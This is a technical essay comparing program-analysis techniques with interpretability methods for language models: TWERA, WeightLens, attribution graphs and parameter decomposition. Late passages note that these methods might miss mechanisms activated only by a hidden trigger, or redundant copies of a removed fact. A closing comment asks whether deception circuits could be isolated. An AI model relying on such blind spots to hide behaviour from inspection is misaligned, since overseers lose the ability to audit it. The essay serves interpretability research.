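$$\text{ERA}_{s \to t} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\right] w_{s \to t},$$

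where the average runs over the tokens in a body of text, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average strength of the direct connection, counting only tokens on which the target is active. Weak activations often have no single meaning, so the target-weighted form, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

$$\text{TWERA}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, w_{s \to t}.$$

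Suppose a target has an activation of 2 on ten tokens and 0 on all others. One source has a virtual weight of 0.9 to the target but is never active on those ten tokens, so its TWERA is zero. Another source has a virtual weight of only 0.3 but has an activation of 1 on eight of the ten, so its TWERA is $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$ and it ranks higher.

Ameisen and colleagues tried this on a feature of their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Sorting by TWERA removed many of those and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for Ultimate frisbee. But some connections with extremely small virtual weights also rose to the top, so the TWERA ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. Both scores leave out connections through attention.

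A more serious flaw is that the scores can delete real connections. Ameisen and colleagues say only that TWERA doesn't handle inhibition well, but the formulas show how badly it can fail. Suppose a source with an activation of 1 has a virtual weight of $-w$ to a target that would otherwise have an activation of 1. The source lowers the target's activation to $1 - w$, or to zero if $w$ is 1 or more. On each such token, the product in the numerator of TWERA, multiplied by the virtual weight, is

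$$(1 - w) \times 1 \times (-w) = -w(1 - w).$$

This is largest in magnitude when $w = 0.5$ and falls to zero when $w = 1$. ERA keeps growing with $w$ but also drops to zero once the target is off. A feature that halves another's activation therefore gets a clear score, but one that always switches the other off scores zero. Two features whose topics never appear together also score zero, so a filter based on co-activation deletes the connection in both of these cases.

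Claude 3.5 Haiku may contain connections of this kind, since its features for familiar people suppress its "can't answer" features. If a direct connection always suppresses such a feature completely, ERA and TWERA will both omit that connection, even though it helps explain why the model answers. One fix would be to count the tokens on which the target would have been active without the source. This requires recording the target's input before the threshold is applied, as well as its activation.

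Program profiles don't have this gap, because skipping a piece of code is a jump that the profile counts. Otherwise the two methods have a similar structure, since both take a fixed graph and weight it using recorded runs. Effectiveness scores do this too, though they measure changes in the model's predictions. The main difference is that a compiler keeps code with a count of zero, while the filter removes connections that score zero, so someone reading the shortlist never sees them.

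### Confirming a warning with a run

Running a program can also test individual results of a static analysis. *Check 'n' crash* (2005) describes a tool that does this for Java programs. ESC/Java, a static checker, uses theorem proving to infer abstract conditions under which a program would fail. A constraint solver then finds specific values that meet those conditions, and JCrasher turns them into test cases. Running the test cases shows whether the error is real, which eliminates the spurious warnings ESC/Java gives on its own.

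The same approach would help with the jump table, where the interval analysis and the test suite together left entries 2 and 3 undecided. The byte 2 should reach entry 2, and running the program on it confirms that it does. The byte 3 looks as if it should reach entry 3, but the program rejects it. That is a good reason to drop the warning about entry 3, but it doesn't prove that no other byte reaches it. Dropping warnings that a run doesn't confirm therefore removes false alarms at the risk of missing real errors.

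WeightLens applies this idea to transcoder features. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, designed it to describe features from weights, without the large body of text that TWERA requires. It works through the model from the earliest layer to the last and takes three steps for each feature:

1. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the embeddings of all the tokens and keeps those with exceptionally high scores, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model. It does the same with the decoder vector to find tokens that the feature promotes in the output.
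2. It finds features in earlier layers with exceptionally strong connections to this one (3 standard deviations) and adds the tokens that activate them to the list of candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate input token by itself and keeps those that activate the feature.

A feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to forms of the word "all" shows why the last two steps matter. The tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which have nothing to do with "all" and don't activate the feature. But it has a very strong connection from a feature two layers earlier, whose most strongly connected tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL". In an attribution graph for "The team completed all", the earlier feature contributed 8.03 to the later one, almost as much as the 8.91 that came directly from the word "all".

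WeightLens produced a confirmed description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features respond only to particular contexts. On a sample of about 250 features per layer in Gemma, the descriptions were about as good as, or better than, those that language models wrote from examples of text that activated the feature. They were generally clearer but less complete, as the features often also responded to things the descriptions left out.

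The confirming run can also reject a connection that looks real. A feature in the third layer of Gemma (counting from zero) responds to Python code for drawing graphs, and it has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". WeightLens drops these words from the description because they don't activate the later feature by themselves, but it includes "receptor", which does. The connection from "plots" may still matter in real code, where other words supply the rest of the input.

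*Check 'n' Crash* and WeightLens have the same structure: static analysis generates specific inputs, and running them eliminates those that don't work. A crash in *Check 'n' Crash* proves that the program has the fault, whereas a successful run in WeightLens proves only that the token activates the feature, possibly through a connection other than the one that suggested it. Confirming that connection would require removing it and running the token again.

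Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed a second method, CircuitLens, for features that depend on context. It starts with runs of the model, sampling 100 passages for each feature with activations from weak to strong. It then calculates which earlier tokens contributed through attention heads and hides the others, which makes the pattern easier to see. For a feature that activates on "on" and certain verbs, it also calculated which of the model's next words the feature had influenced. These included "the basis of" and "based on", which the activations alone did not show.

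CircuitLens also groups the passages that activate a feature by the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the activation. This can separate different causes of the feature's activation. Features in layer 7 of Gemma had 4.5 such groups on average, compared with 1.05 in layer 0, where nearly all features respond to single tokens. A language model describes each group and then combines the descriptions.

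The descriptions based on 24 million tokens of text were competitive with those that other methods based on 2.3 billion. They still improved with more text, and adding the tokens found by WeightLens made them less sensitive to the choice of text. But for all the methods compared, changing a single feature rarely changed the model's output in the way the feature's description implied, possibly because other features have much the same effect.

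### Proving what the runs suggest

Daikon works in the opposite direction from *Check 'n' Crash*, starting with recorded runs and guessing a program's invariants from them. Invariants are properties that always hold at a given point in the program. Daikon records the values of variables whenever a function starts or ends and checks them against a fixed list of properties, such as $a \le x \le b$, $x \le y$ and $z = ax + by + c$. It tries each property on every variable, pair or triple to which it could apply, and drops it for those variables at the first counterexample. It then reports the remaining properties that are unlikely to have held by chance.

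Nimmer and Ernst (2001), in *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, inserted Daikon's guesses into Java programs and had ESC/Java try to prove them. These are the results for two textbook programs, one that implements a stack and one that keeps track of disjoint sets:

| | Stack | Disjoint sets |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 40 | 30 |
| Invariants that Daikon guessed | 88 | 144 |
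| Invariants that ESC/Java could express | 70 | 82 |
| Invariants that ESC/Java proved | 70 | 80 |

Two of the proved invariants for the stack together establish that the function for removing the top item returns nothing if and only if the stack was empty. The two unproved invariants for disjoint sets were false. For example, Daikon had inferred that the second-to-last element never points to the last one, because no test had made it do so.

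Most of the proved invariants followed from others, and both programs are tiny. For seven other programs, ESC/Java could not prove everything that Daikon guessed. The most common problem was a guess that reflected the tests, such as an upper limit of 19,719,720 on the denominator of a fraction. The proofs also assume that no other object shares certain data. The system adds this assumption automatically without checking the code, which Nimmer and Ernst acknowledge is potentially unsafe.

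False inferences can be useful. In one program, the tests always checked that a stack wasn't empty before removing an item, so Daikon inferred that the removal never returned an empty result. The programmers learned from this that they had no test for removing an item from an empty stack.

A guess can be true even if the analysis fails to prove it. In the jump-table example, testing the bytes 0, 1, 4 and 7 suggests that $i \le 1$ at the jump, which is false. Adding the byte 2 changes the guess to $i \le 2$, which is true, but interval analysis can't prove it because the tightest bound it can establish is $i \le 3$.

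Compact proofs and certified circuits follow this pattern in small networks. Researchers use experiments or an automatic search to propose a mechanism, then prove that it works for every input in some set. However, people write the explanations for compact proofs, whereas Daikon generates its candidates automatically.

Researchers have guessed many properties of large language models but haven't proved them. Daikon looks for properties such as "these two features are never active together", and anyone who uses co-activation to discard connections relies on many such guesses. Proving them would make static analysis more precise. In the pentagon example, interval analysis produced a warning because two neighbouring features could together contribute up to 1.85 to a target with a threshold of 1. If the analyst could prove that the neighbours are never active together, the maximum would fall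 to 0.93 and the warning would disappear.

In a language model, such a proof would have to bound the activations of both features over all prompts, and worst-case bounds grow too quickly from layer to layer. The analogy with binary analysis is therefore only a loose one for these models. Researchers can test a guess by running the model on more text, but this does not prove it.

### Reading the weights for one task

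Static analysis can be more precise when it has fewer inputs to cover. Programmers restrict the inputs with a precondition, a requirement that a function's callers must meet. In Nimmer and Ernst's example, the function that creates a stack requires a capacity of at least zero. With this precondition, ESC/Java proved that the new array has exactly the requested length and that the stack starts empty. The proof covers every allowed capacity, not only those in the tests. Without such annotations, ESC/Java warned of many potential errors in the program.

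Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the domain in a similar way when they studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", where a and b run from 0 to 99, kept only features active on at least 10 of them, and read the virtual weights between those features. Most connections in this restricted set were easy to interpret, and they formed a more general version of the circuit the team had found for 36 + 59. In the smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems. These form about 4.3 million pairs, too many to read one at a time, so the team built an interactive interface.

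The domain is small enough that a grid with 100 rows and 100 columns can show a feature's activation for every pair of numbers. Diagonal stripes, for example, indicate a feature that depends on the sum.

Some of the features detect one of the two numbers, or a property of it such as its last digit. These lead to "lookup table" features, which respond to combinations such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup features lead to features for properties of the sum. For 36 + 59, one path computes the sum's last digit, 5, and a less precise path estimates the sum at around 92. Together they give 95. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

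A short argument explains why the model needs lookup features. Suppose a feature adds separate contributions from the two numbers, $f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y)$, and activates if the total exceeds a threshold. Then

$$f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature activates for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one on the right must as well. The feature would therefore also activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and so can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. This conclusion requires no runs at all and holds whatever the weights are.

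Restricting the features in this way avoids part of the problem with suppression. Each feature is selected based on its own activity, so a suppressor and its target both remain if each is active on ten prompts, even if they are never active on the same one. The restriction still removes any feature that the model suppresses on every addition prompt.

The cut-off of ten would also remove any feature that responds only to a single sum below 9 or above 189. For example, a feature that activated only when the sum was 5 would be active on just six prompts, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0.

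The likeness to a precondition is structural, since in both cases the analyst limits the inputs and then draws general conclusions from code or weights. But ESC/Java proves its conclusions, while people judged whether the connections between features made sense. The graph also omits connections through attention and doesn't show what the same features do in other kinds of text.

### Finding inputs that reach unseen code

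If no test has run a piece of code, an analyst may want an input that reaches it. Fuzzing searches for one by changing existing inputs at random and keeping those that reach new code. Symbolic execution treats the input as unknown, collects the conditions along a path and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies them. Fuzzing is fast but rarely guesses a specific value that a branch requires. Symbolic execution can calculate that value, but the number of paths can double at every branch.

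*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) combines fuzzing with constraint solving. The system runs a fuzzer until the fuzzer stops finding new paths, then follows its inputs through the program and solves for inputs that take branches it has missed. The fuzzer continues from these. In one program, which models electrical circuits, a four-byte number has to be either 13,980 or 809,110. A random number has about a one in two billion chance of being right, and the fuzzer stopped finding new paths after reaching 58 basic blocks. The solver found both values. After three rounds of solving and fuzzing over about two and a quarter hours, Driller crashed the program, which neither method had done alone.

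Stephens and colleagues tested 126 programs from a security competition, with up to 24 hours for each:

| Method | Programs crashed |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| Fuzzing alone | 68 |
| Either of these | 71 |
| Driller | 77 |

The fuzzer got stuck on 41 programs. The solver found new inputs for 13 of them, which led to nine more crashes, but found none for the other 28. In those 13 programs, the fuzzer's first attempt had found 28.4% of the transitions between blocks observed in the experiment. The solver's inputs added 15.1%, and fuzzing from those inputs added the remaining 56.5%. A few well-chosen inputs therefore let the fuzzer reach much more code. The comparison with plain fuzzing isn't entirely fair, however, because Driller had 64 extra processor cores for solving. In *Statically-Directed Dynamic Automated Test Generation*, Babić, Martignoni and colleagues (2011)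 used static analysis of a binary to decide which paths to explore first when generating tests.

The equivalent for a network is to find an input that activates a chosen feature. WeightLens does a simple version of this by reading likely tokens from the weights and trying them, but a feature that depends on context may need a particular combination of words. DeepXplore uses gradients to change an image until inactive neurons activate. Gradients are harder to use with text, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed gradually. A gradient search is also more like a better fuzzer than a solver, because if it fails, the analyst doesn't know whether a suitable input exists. A solver could prove that no byte reaches entry 3 of the jump table.

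Neural network verifiers come closer to Driller's solver. They can determine whether any input in a region produces an output above a limit, and an analyst could apply the same check to a neuron inside the network. In the small network from the previous section, the neuron $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ is active exactly when $x > 0.5$. The similarity to Driller's solver is structural for networks that a verifier can handle.

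Testing a chosen weight is harder, because its source must be active, its target must be close enough to threshold for the weight to matter, and the effect must reach the output. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of individual weights searches an existing body of text for places where a weight matters, so it would miss a weight that matters only after a hidden trigger that the text doesn't contain.

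A search for new inputs could vary a prompt to increase the difference between the outputs with and without the weight. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling similarly uses gradients to make inputs that produce a chosen output token more common. Like Driller, such methods for language models are meant to reach behaviour that ordinary inputs leave untested, but they have no solver that can calculate the required input or prove that no such input exists.

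### Forcing a path without an input

Forced execution makes a program take chosen branches without searching for an input that would lead it there. *X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) runs a binary on random values, then runs it again with selected branches forced to go the other way. Forcing a branch often leaves the program without data it needs, which would normally make it crash. When the program tries to use an invalid memory address, X-Force allocates new memory and redirects the faulty pointer and all related ones to it so the run can continue.

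The researchers used this on a malicious program that obeyed commands from a remote server. The server was no longer running, so an ordinary run could not have shown what the commands did. In about five hours, 800 forced runs revealed several behaviours that an earlier manual analysis had not reported, including deleting every file on the disk.

They also counted the indirect calls found in standard benchmark programs. Ordinary runs used all the inputs supplied with the benchmarks, while the static analysis, LLVM, worked from the source code and matched calls to functions by their type:

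| Program | Ordinary runs | Forced runs | Static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gcc`, a compiler | 169 | 1,720 | 9,141 |
| `eon` | 60 | 121 | 28,802 |
| `vortex` | 28 | 30 | 340 |
| `perlbmk`, the Perl interpreter | 225 | 151 | not given |

For the first three programs, the forced runs found every call that the ordinary runs found. Peng and colleagues checked a random selection of the additional calls by hand and judged them all possible. They say that most of those reported by LLVM are impossible, although no complete list of the real calls exists. Forced execution did worse on `perlbmk`, missing 122 of the calls seen in ordinary runs and finding 48 new ones. The calls in that program depend on structures it builds from real Perl code, and forcing branches doesn't create enough of these structures.

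Unlike an ordinary run, a forced run can produce false alarms. If an analyst runs the jump-table example on the byte 3 and forces execution past the check, the program jumps to entry 3, which no input can reach. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that X-Force may follow infeasible paths, but argue that it does so only in a small part of each run. In `gcc`, X-Force forced an average of 12.9 out of 29,847 branch outcomes.

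Ablation and patching do something similar to networks. Patching replaces part of a network's state with values from elsewhere, such as another prompt. The rest of the network then runs as usual. Ameisen and colleagues used an intervention of this kind on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Suppressing either the features for Michael Jordan or those for "sport" greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but affected the other group of features less. This supports the attribution graph, which showed two parallel paths to the answer.

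Intervening on a network may put it in a state that no prompt can produce. Researchers often set transcoder features to negative multiples of their recorded activations, but these features are never negative in an ordinary run. Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention at its recorded values, so it does not respond to the intervention.

The design of the intervention can also affect the result. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through other features in layer 13 and later. The team's method prevents a change from having knock-on effects within the range of layers it modifies, so extending that range beyond layer 13 reduces the effect on the output, even though the features for "Analytics" are no less important.

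Forced execution and these interventions are similar in structure, since both overwrite an intermediate state and observe what follows. They show what the rest of the system would do in that state, but not whether the state can occur. Researchers usually use them for different purposes, however. Analysts use X-Force to find unknown behaviour, while they typically use ablations to test the role of parts they have already identified. Switching on an inactive feature, as in the experiment that replaced Texas with California, is closer to forcing a branch than ablation is.

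An impossible state is also harder to notice in a network. X-Force repaired an average of 95 errors in each run of `gcc`, and each error was a sign that the program lacked something it normally has. A network produces an output from almost any set of activations, so no similar errors alert the researcher. The researcher can check by looking for an ordinary prompt that produces the same combination of features and seeing whether the model responds the same way.

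## Parameter decomposition: dividing the weights by their effects on inputs

Parameter decomposition uses runs of a network to divide its weights into units that add up to the original weights. WeightLens, TWERA and ablation instead use runs to rank or test units that are already defined, whether neurons, attention heads or transcoder features. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They developed it mainly at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

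VPD has two predecessors. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) divided a network into components that were each as large as the whole network, so it required a lot of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) used much smaller components and tested them by removing some at random. VPD also searches for the removals that do the most damage.

### Pieces of a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix as

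$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^T + \Delta.$$

Each term $U_c V_c^T$ is a rank-one matrix. Its output on input $x$ is $U_c\,(V_c \cdot x)$, a multiple of $U_c$ that depends only on the component of $x$ along $V_c$. There can be more terms than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows them to separate mechanisms in superposition. $\Delta$ is the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of these terms, and training keeps it small.

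The division into pieces depends on the inputs as well as the weights. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is the sum of one piece that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second. It is also the sum of one piece that copies the part of the input along (1, 1) and one that copies the part along (1, −1). If every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), each needs only one piece of the first pair but both pieces of the second. The reverse is true if every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). VPD favors the division in which each input needs fewer pieces, so it can divide the same matrix into different units for different sets of inputs.

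### Which pieces an input needs

For every piece and every token, a second network predicts a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 means that the output depends on the piece, and 0 means that removing the piece should make no difference. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each piece by a mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

A piece with $g = 1$ always stays in full, while a piece with $g = 0$ can be kept, weakened or removed, depending on $r$. The masked model should still give the original output. Half of this test uses random values of $r$, and the other half uses gradient ascent to find values that change the output as much as possible.

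Removing all the seemingly unused pieces at once isn't enough to show that none of them matters, because their effects can cancel. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 2, so VPD has to count both as important.

Training also penalises the total importance, so that each token uses few pieces, and adds a second penalty for pieces that are used often. Without it, one piece could combine two unrelated mechanisms. Up to a constant factor, the second penalty is $50 \log_2 51 \approx 284$ for a piece used on 50 of 100 tokens, but 235 in total for two pieces used on 25 tokens each, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty.

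The resulting decomposition has 9,972 pieces in use across 24 matrices, and an average token needs 205 of them. Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, a level the model had reached after 11.8% of its training compute. Setting the maximum number of pieces to between half and four times the original hardly changed how many VPD used, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features available to them.

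A separate network predicts the importance values, and it is also hard to interpret. Judging by its listed dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

### Static and dynamic analysis of attention

Bushnaq and colleagues use the pieces for what they call static and dynamic analysis of attention. A head's score for a pair of positions depends on the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$. If both matrices are written as sums of pieces, the score is a sum over pairs of a query piece $c$ and a key piece $c'$, apart from the leftover $\Delta$. The second layer (layer 1, counting from zero) has 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, or 720 pairs.

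The model encodes the distance $\tau$ between two positions by rotating the vectors it compares, which is written as a matrix $R_\tau$. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalised residual streams at the two positions, the data-dependent interaction strength in head $h$ is

$$(V_c \cdot x_i)\,\left((U^h_c)^T R_\tau\, U^h_{c'}\right)\,(V_{c'} \cdot x_j).$$

This is the pair's contribution to the attention score on one prompt. The static interaction strength replaces the activations with fixed quantities:

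$$\left(\sigma_c \|V_c\|\, U^h_c\right)^T R_\tau \left(\sigma_{c'} \|V_{c'}\|\, U^h_{c'}\right).$$

Here $\|V_c\|$ is the length of $V_c$, and $\sigma_c$ is the sign (1 or −1) of the piece's average activation on tokens where it is important. Everything in the formula except $\sigma_c$ comes from the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues say they "cheat slightly" by taking $\sigma_c$ from the data.

Reversing both $U_c$ and $V_c$ leaves a piece unchanged, so the middle factor alone can't show whether a pair attracts attention or repels it. Suppose $V_c \cdot x_i = -2$, the middle factor is 0.5 and $V_{c'} \cdot x_j = 3$. The pair then contributes −3. Reversing both vectors of the query piece changes the activation to 2 and the middle factor to −0.5, but the contribution is still −3.

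An average sign can be wrong for a particular token. Bushnaq and colleagues found some evidence that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. For such a piece, the static measure would give the wrong direction for one of the computations. It also doesn't show how often the two pieces are active together.

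Static analysis of layer 1 singled out the query piece q:316 and the key piece k:329. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, as expected if they direct attention to the previous token. This holds in several heads, including head 1, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%.

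To confirm this, the team removed query pieces from the model one at a time and measured the average attention at each distance. Removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had strongly attended to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. This establishes the role of q:316 but not of its pairing with k:329, because q:316 also works with other key pieces, such as k:119, which responds to punctuation and line breaks and interacts with q:316 most strongly at longer distances. The dynamic analysis provides evidence for the pair's role, because subtracting only the pair's contribution from the scores on individual prompts also eliminated the attention to recent tokens.

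Static analysis also helped explain a puzzling result from the runs. The query piece q:308 activates strongly on most forms of "is", "seems" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there". According to the static measure, its strongest partners are k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds mainly to "there". Without one of these words earlier in the text, q:308 has little to attend to. The pair q:308 and k:218 can also wrongly direct attention from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

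### A lookup table that explains nothing

Bushnaq and colleagues want to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model, and they use an extreme example to show how this could go wrong. In the example, each input $x$ in a dataset has its own component $\theta_x$, which gives the model's output on that input and is declared important only there. One more component, important nowhere, makes the components sum to the original parameters. Each input needs only one component, and every output matches the model's. But the components form a lookup table of the dataset, which doesn't explain how the model works or extend to new inputs.

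For example, a model with a single weight of 2 computes $y = 2x$, and its dataset contains the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The lookup table has three components, one for each input, each with a weight of 2, and a leftover of −4, so the total is 2. On the input 1, the first component alone gives the right answer, 2. If the second component, which is supposedly unused, stays in as well, the weight is 4 and the answer is wrong. Requiring that unused components can be removed in any combination rules out this table. The sensible decomposition, a single component with a weight of 2 that every input uses, meets this requirement.

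A milder form of this problem appears in real explanations. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest pieces that still produce this prediction. When they removed all the others, six pieces were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. The six form two paths, one that carries forward the information that "princess" is female and one that uses "lost" to predict a pronoun. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when a short adversarial search chose which of the other pieces to keep, because the six can produce "her" but can't suppress competing predictions.

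Requiring the set to withstand such searches produced one with 150 pieces, and the worst removals found lowered the probability only to 0.443. The team traced only the main paths through this set. A set for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the 150-piece set at the same positions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are also too small because researchers found them without testing adversarial removals.

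### Joining the explanations of two inputs

If unused pieces really are removable in any combination, explanations can be joined. Let $S_1$ be the pieces that input $x_1$ needs and $S_2$ those that $x_2$ needs, and let $f(x \mid S)$ be the model's output when it keeps only the pieces in $S$. Then

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2).$$

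The additional pieces from $S_2$ are unused on $x_1$, and those from $S_1$ are unused on $x_2$, so keeping them makes no difference. The lookup table fails this test.

Merging traces of a program is similar. In the jump-table example, bytes 0 and 1 run the code at entries 0 and 1, respectively. A program that keeps only the code from these two runs still handles both bytes correctly, because the code for one byte doesn't run on the other and so can't interfere. Programs have this property automatically, but in a network, every piece acts on every input unless the input has no component along the direction that piece reads, so training has to make the unused pieces harmless.

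A trace lists every instruction that ran, including those with no effect on the result, while VPD's causal importance is meant to identify the pieces the output depended on. But a third prompt may need pieces that neither $S_1$ nor $S_2$ contains, just as the byte 2 needs the code at entry 2, so joining the two sets may not be enough. The condition also concerns only outputs. Each edge between pieces in the team's attribution graphs is a gradient computed on a single prompt, and joining the sets doesn't make one prompt's edges valid on the other.

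Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) provide a related check in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. (Sharkey is also an author of the VPD paper.) Their variant decomposes only the mechanisms the model uses on chosen inputs and puts everything else into $\Delta$. They applied it to the same 67-million-parameter model with the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", first separately and then together. The joint decomposition had 77 pieces, and 69 of these closely matched pieces from the separate decompositions: 18 matched only numpy pieces, 19 matched only pandas pieces, and 32 matched pieces from both.

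The explanations of these two prompts therefore mostly add up. However, the same prompts activate 1,708 pieces in the full decomposition. One reason for the difference is that mechanisms that always operate together on the chosen inputs can merge into one piece. As with the identity matrix, the boundaries between pieces depend on which inputs are used.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also tested whether the pieces could be used to predict the effect of changing the weights. In a larger, 12-layer model, they took the pieces specific to the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" and swapped their output directions. The model then completed the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The decomposition had not been trained to allow such swaps, so this is good evidence that the pieces capture the real mechanism, although two memorised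 phrases are an easy case.

### How much robustness is enough

With nearly 10,000 pieces in use, no one can test every combination of removals. Training relies on random samples and a brief adversarial search, and a longer search finds combinations that break the model. For this test, the search had to use the same removals on all 128 sequences in a batch. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model's output:

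| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Assuming natural logarithms, if the original model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model gave that word a probability of 44%, and a divergence of 40.2 would mean a probability of about 3 in $10^{18}$. The condition for joining explanations therefore holds for some combinations of unused pieces but fails badly for others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls the requirement "only partially satisfied".

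However, complete robustness may be the wrong goal. Interference can make each unused piece add a little noise to the output. This noise normally cancels out, but an adversarial search can remove only the pieces that lower a logit, so that the errors all have the same sign, as worst-case proofs assume. Counting all these pieces as important would make the explanation much longer, just to cover a combination that would almost never arise otherwise. The search therefore has to use the same removals across a batch, which makes it harder to exploit noise on particular inputs.

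Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs. This approach is reasonable for an edit with a known purpose, but it can't support a claim about every input. The training text doesn't determine how the pieces should behave in directions that the model's activations never take on that text, so a mechanism that only a hidden trigger activates might not get its own piece.

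Decompositions can also miss redundant mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms can produce an output alone, marking one as unused lowers the penalty on importance, and removing that one does no damage. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two attention layers, either of which was enough, and their decomposition missed many of the pieces involved. Someone trying to erase a fact could therefore remove every piece marked as important and leave a working copy behind.

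The pieces also vary between training runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the directions they read and 0.48 for those they write. Untrained pieces scored about 0.13, and transcoders trained separately for each layer scored 0.81. The team doubts that there is a single correct decomposition.

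### Results on larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD independently on one matrix from each of three larger models. To measure how interpretable the pieces were, they showed a language model four passages on which one piece was important and a fifth on which a different piece was important, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They also deleted the pieces that seemed to affect a chosen feature most and measured how far the change was confined to that feature, compared with deleting random pieces.

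| Model | Odd passage identified, VPD | Odd passage identified, rival method | Precision of edits relative to random, VPD | Precision of edits relative to random, rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two largest models, VPD's pieces were hardly more interpretable than chance, and edits based on them were no more precise than random ones. This is a serious result, but it may partly reflect how VPD was trained. Cao and colleagues, who designed the rival method, used the same VPD penalties for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say the penalty on importance usually needs tuning for each model. Cao and colleagues also trained on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion for the original decomposition.

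The rival method learns features of the activations together with pieces of the weights, and each feature switches one piece on or off. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which is easier in a deep model than training them on the final output. It drops the requirement that unused pieces can be removed in any combination. Its pieces are easier to interpret, but its training doesn't ensure that explanations of different inputs can be joined.

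A reader of *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the post that announced VPD, raised a different concern. The method seems to rely on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, but the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deception, might be active on many. The reply cited the previous-token pair, which VPD isolated even though the model uses it almost everywhere, but acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.
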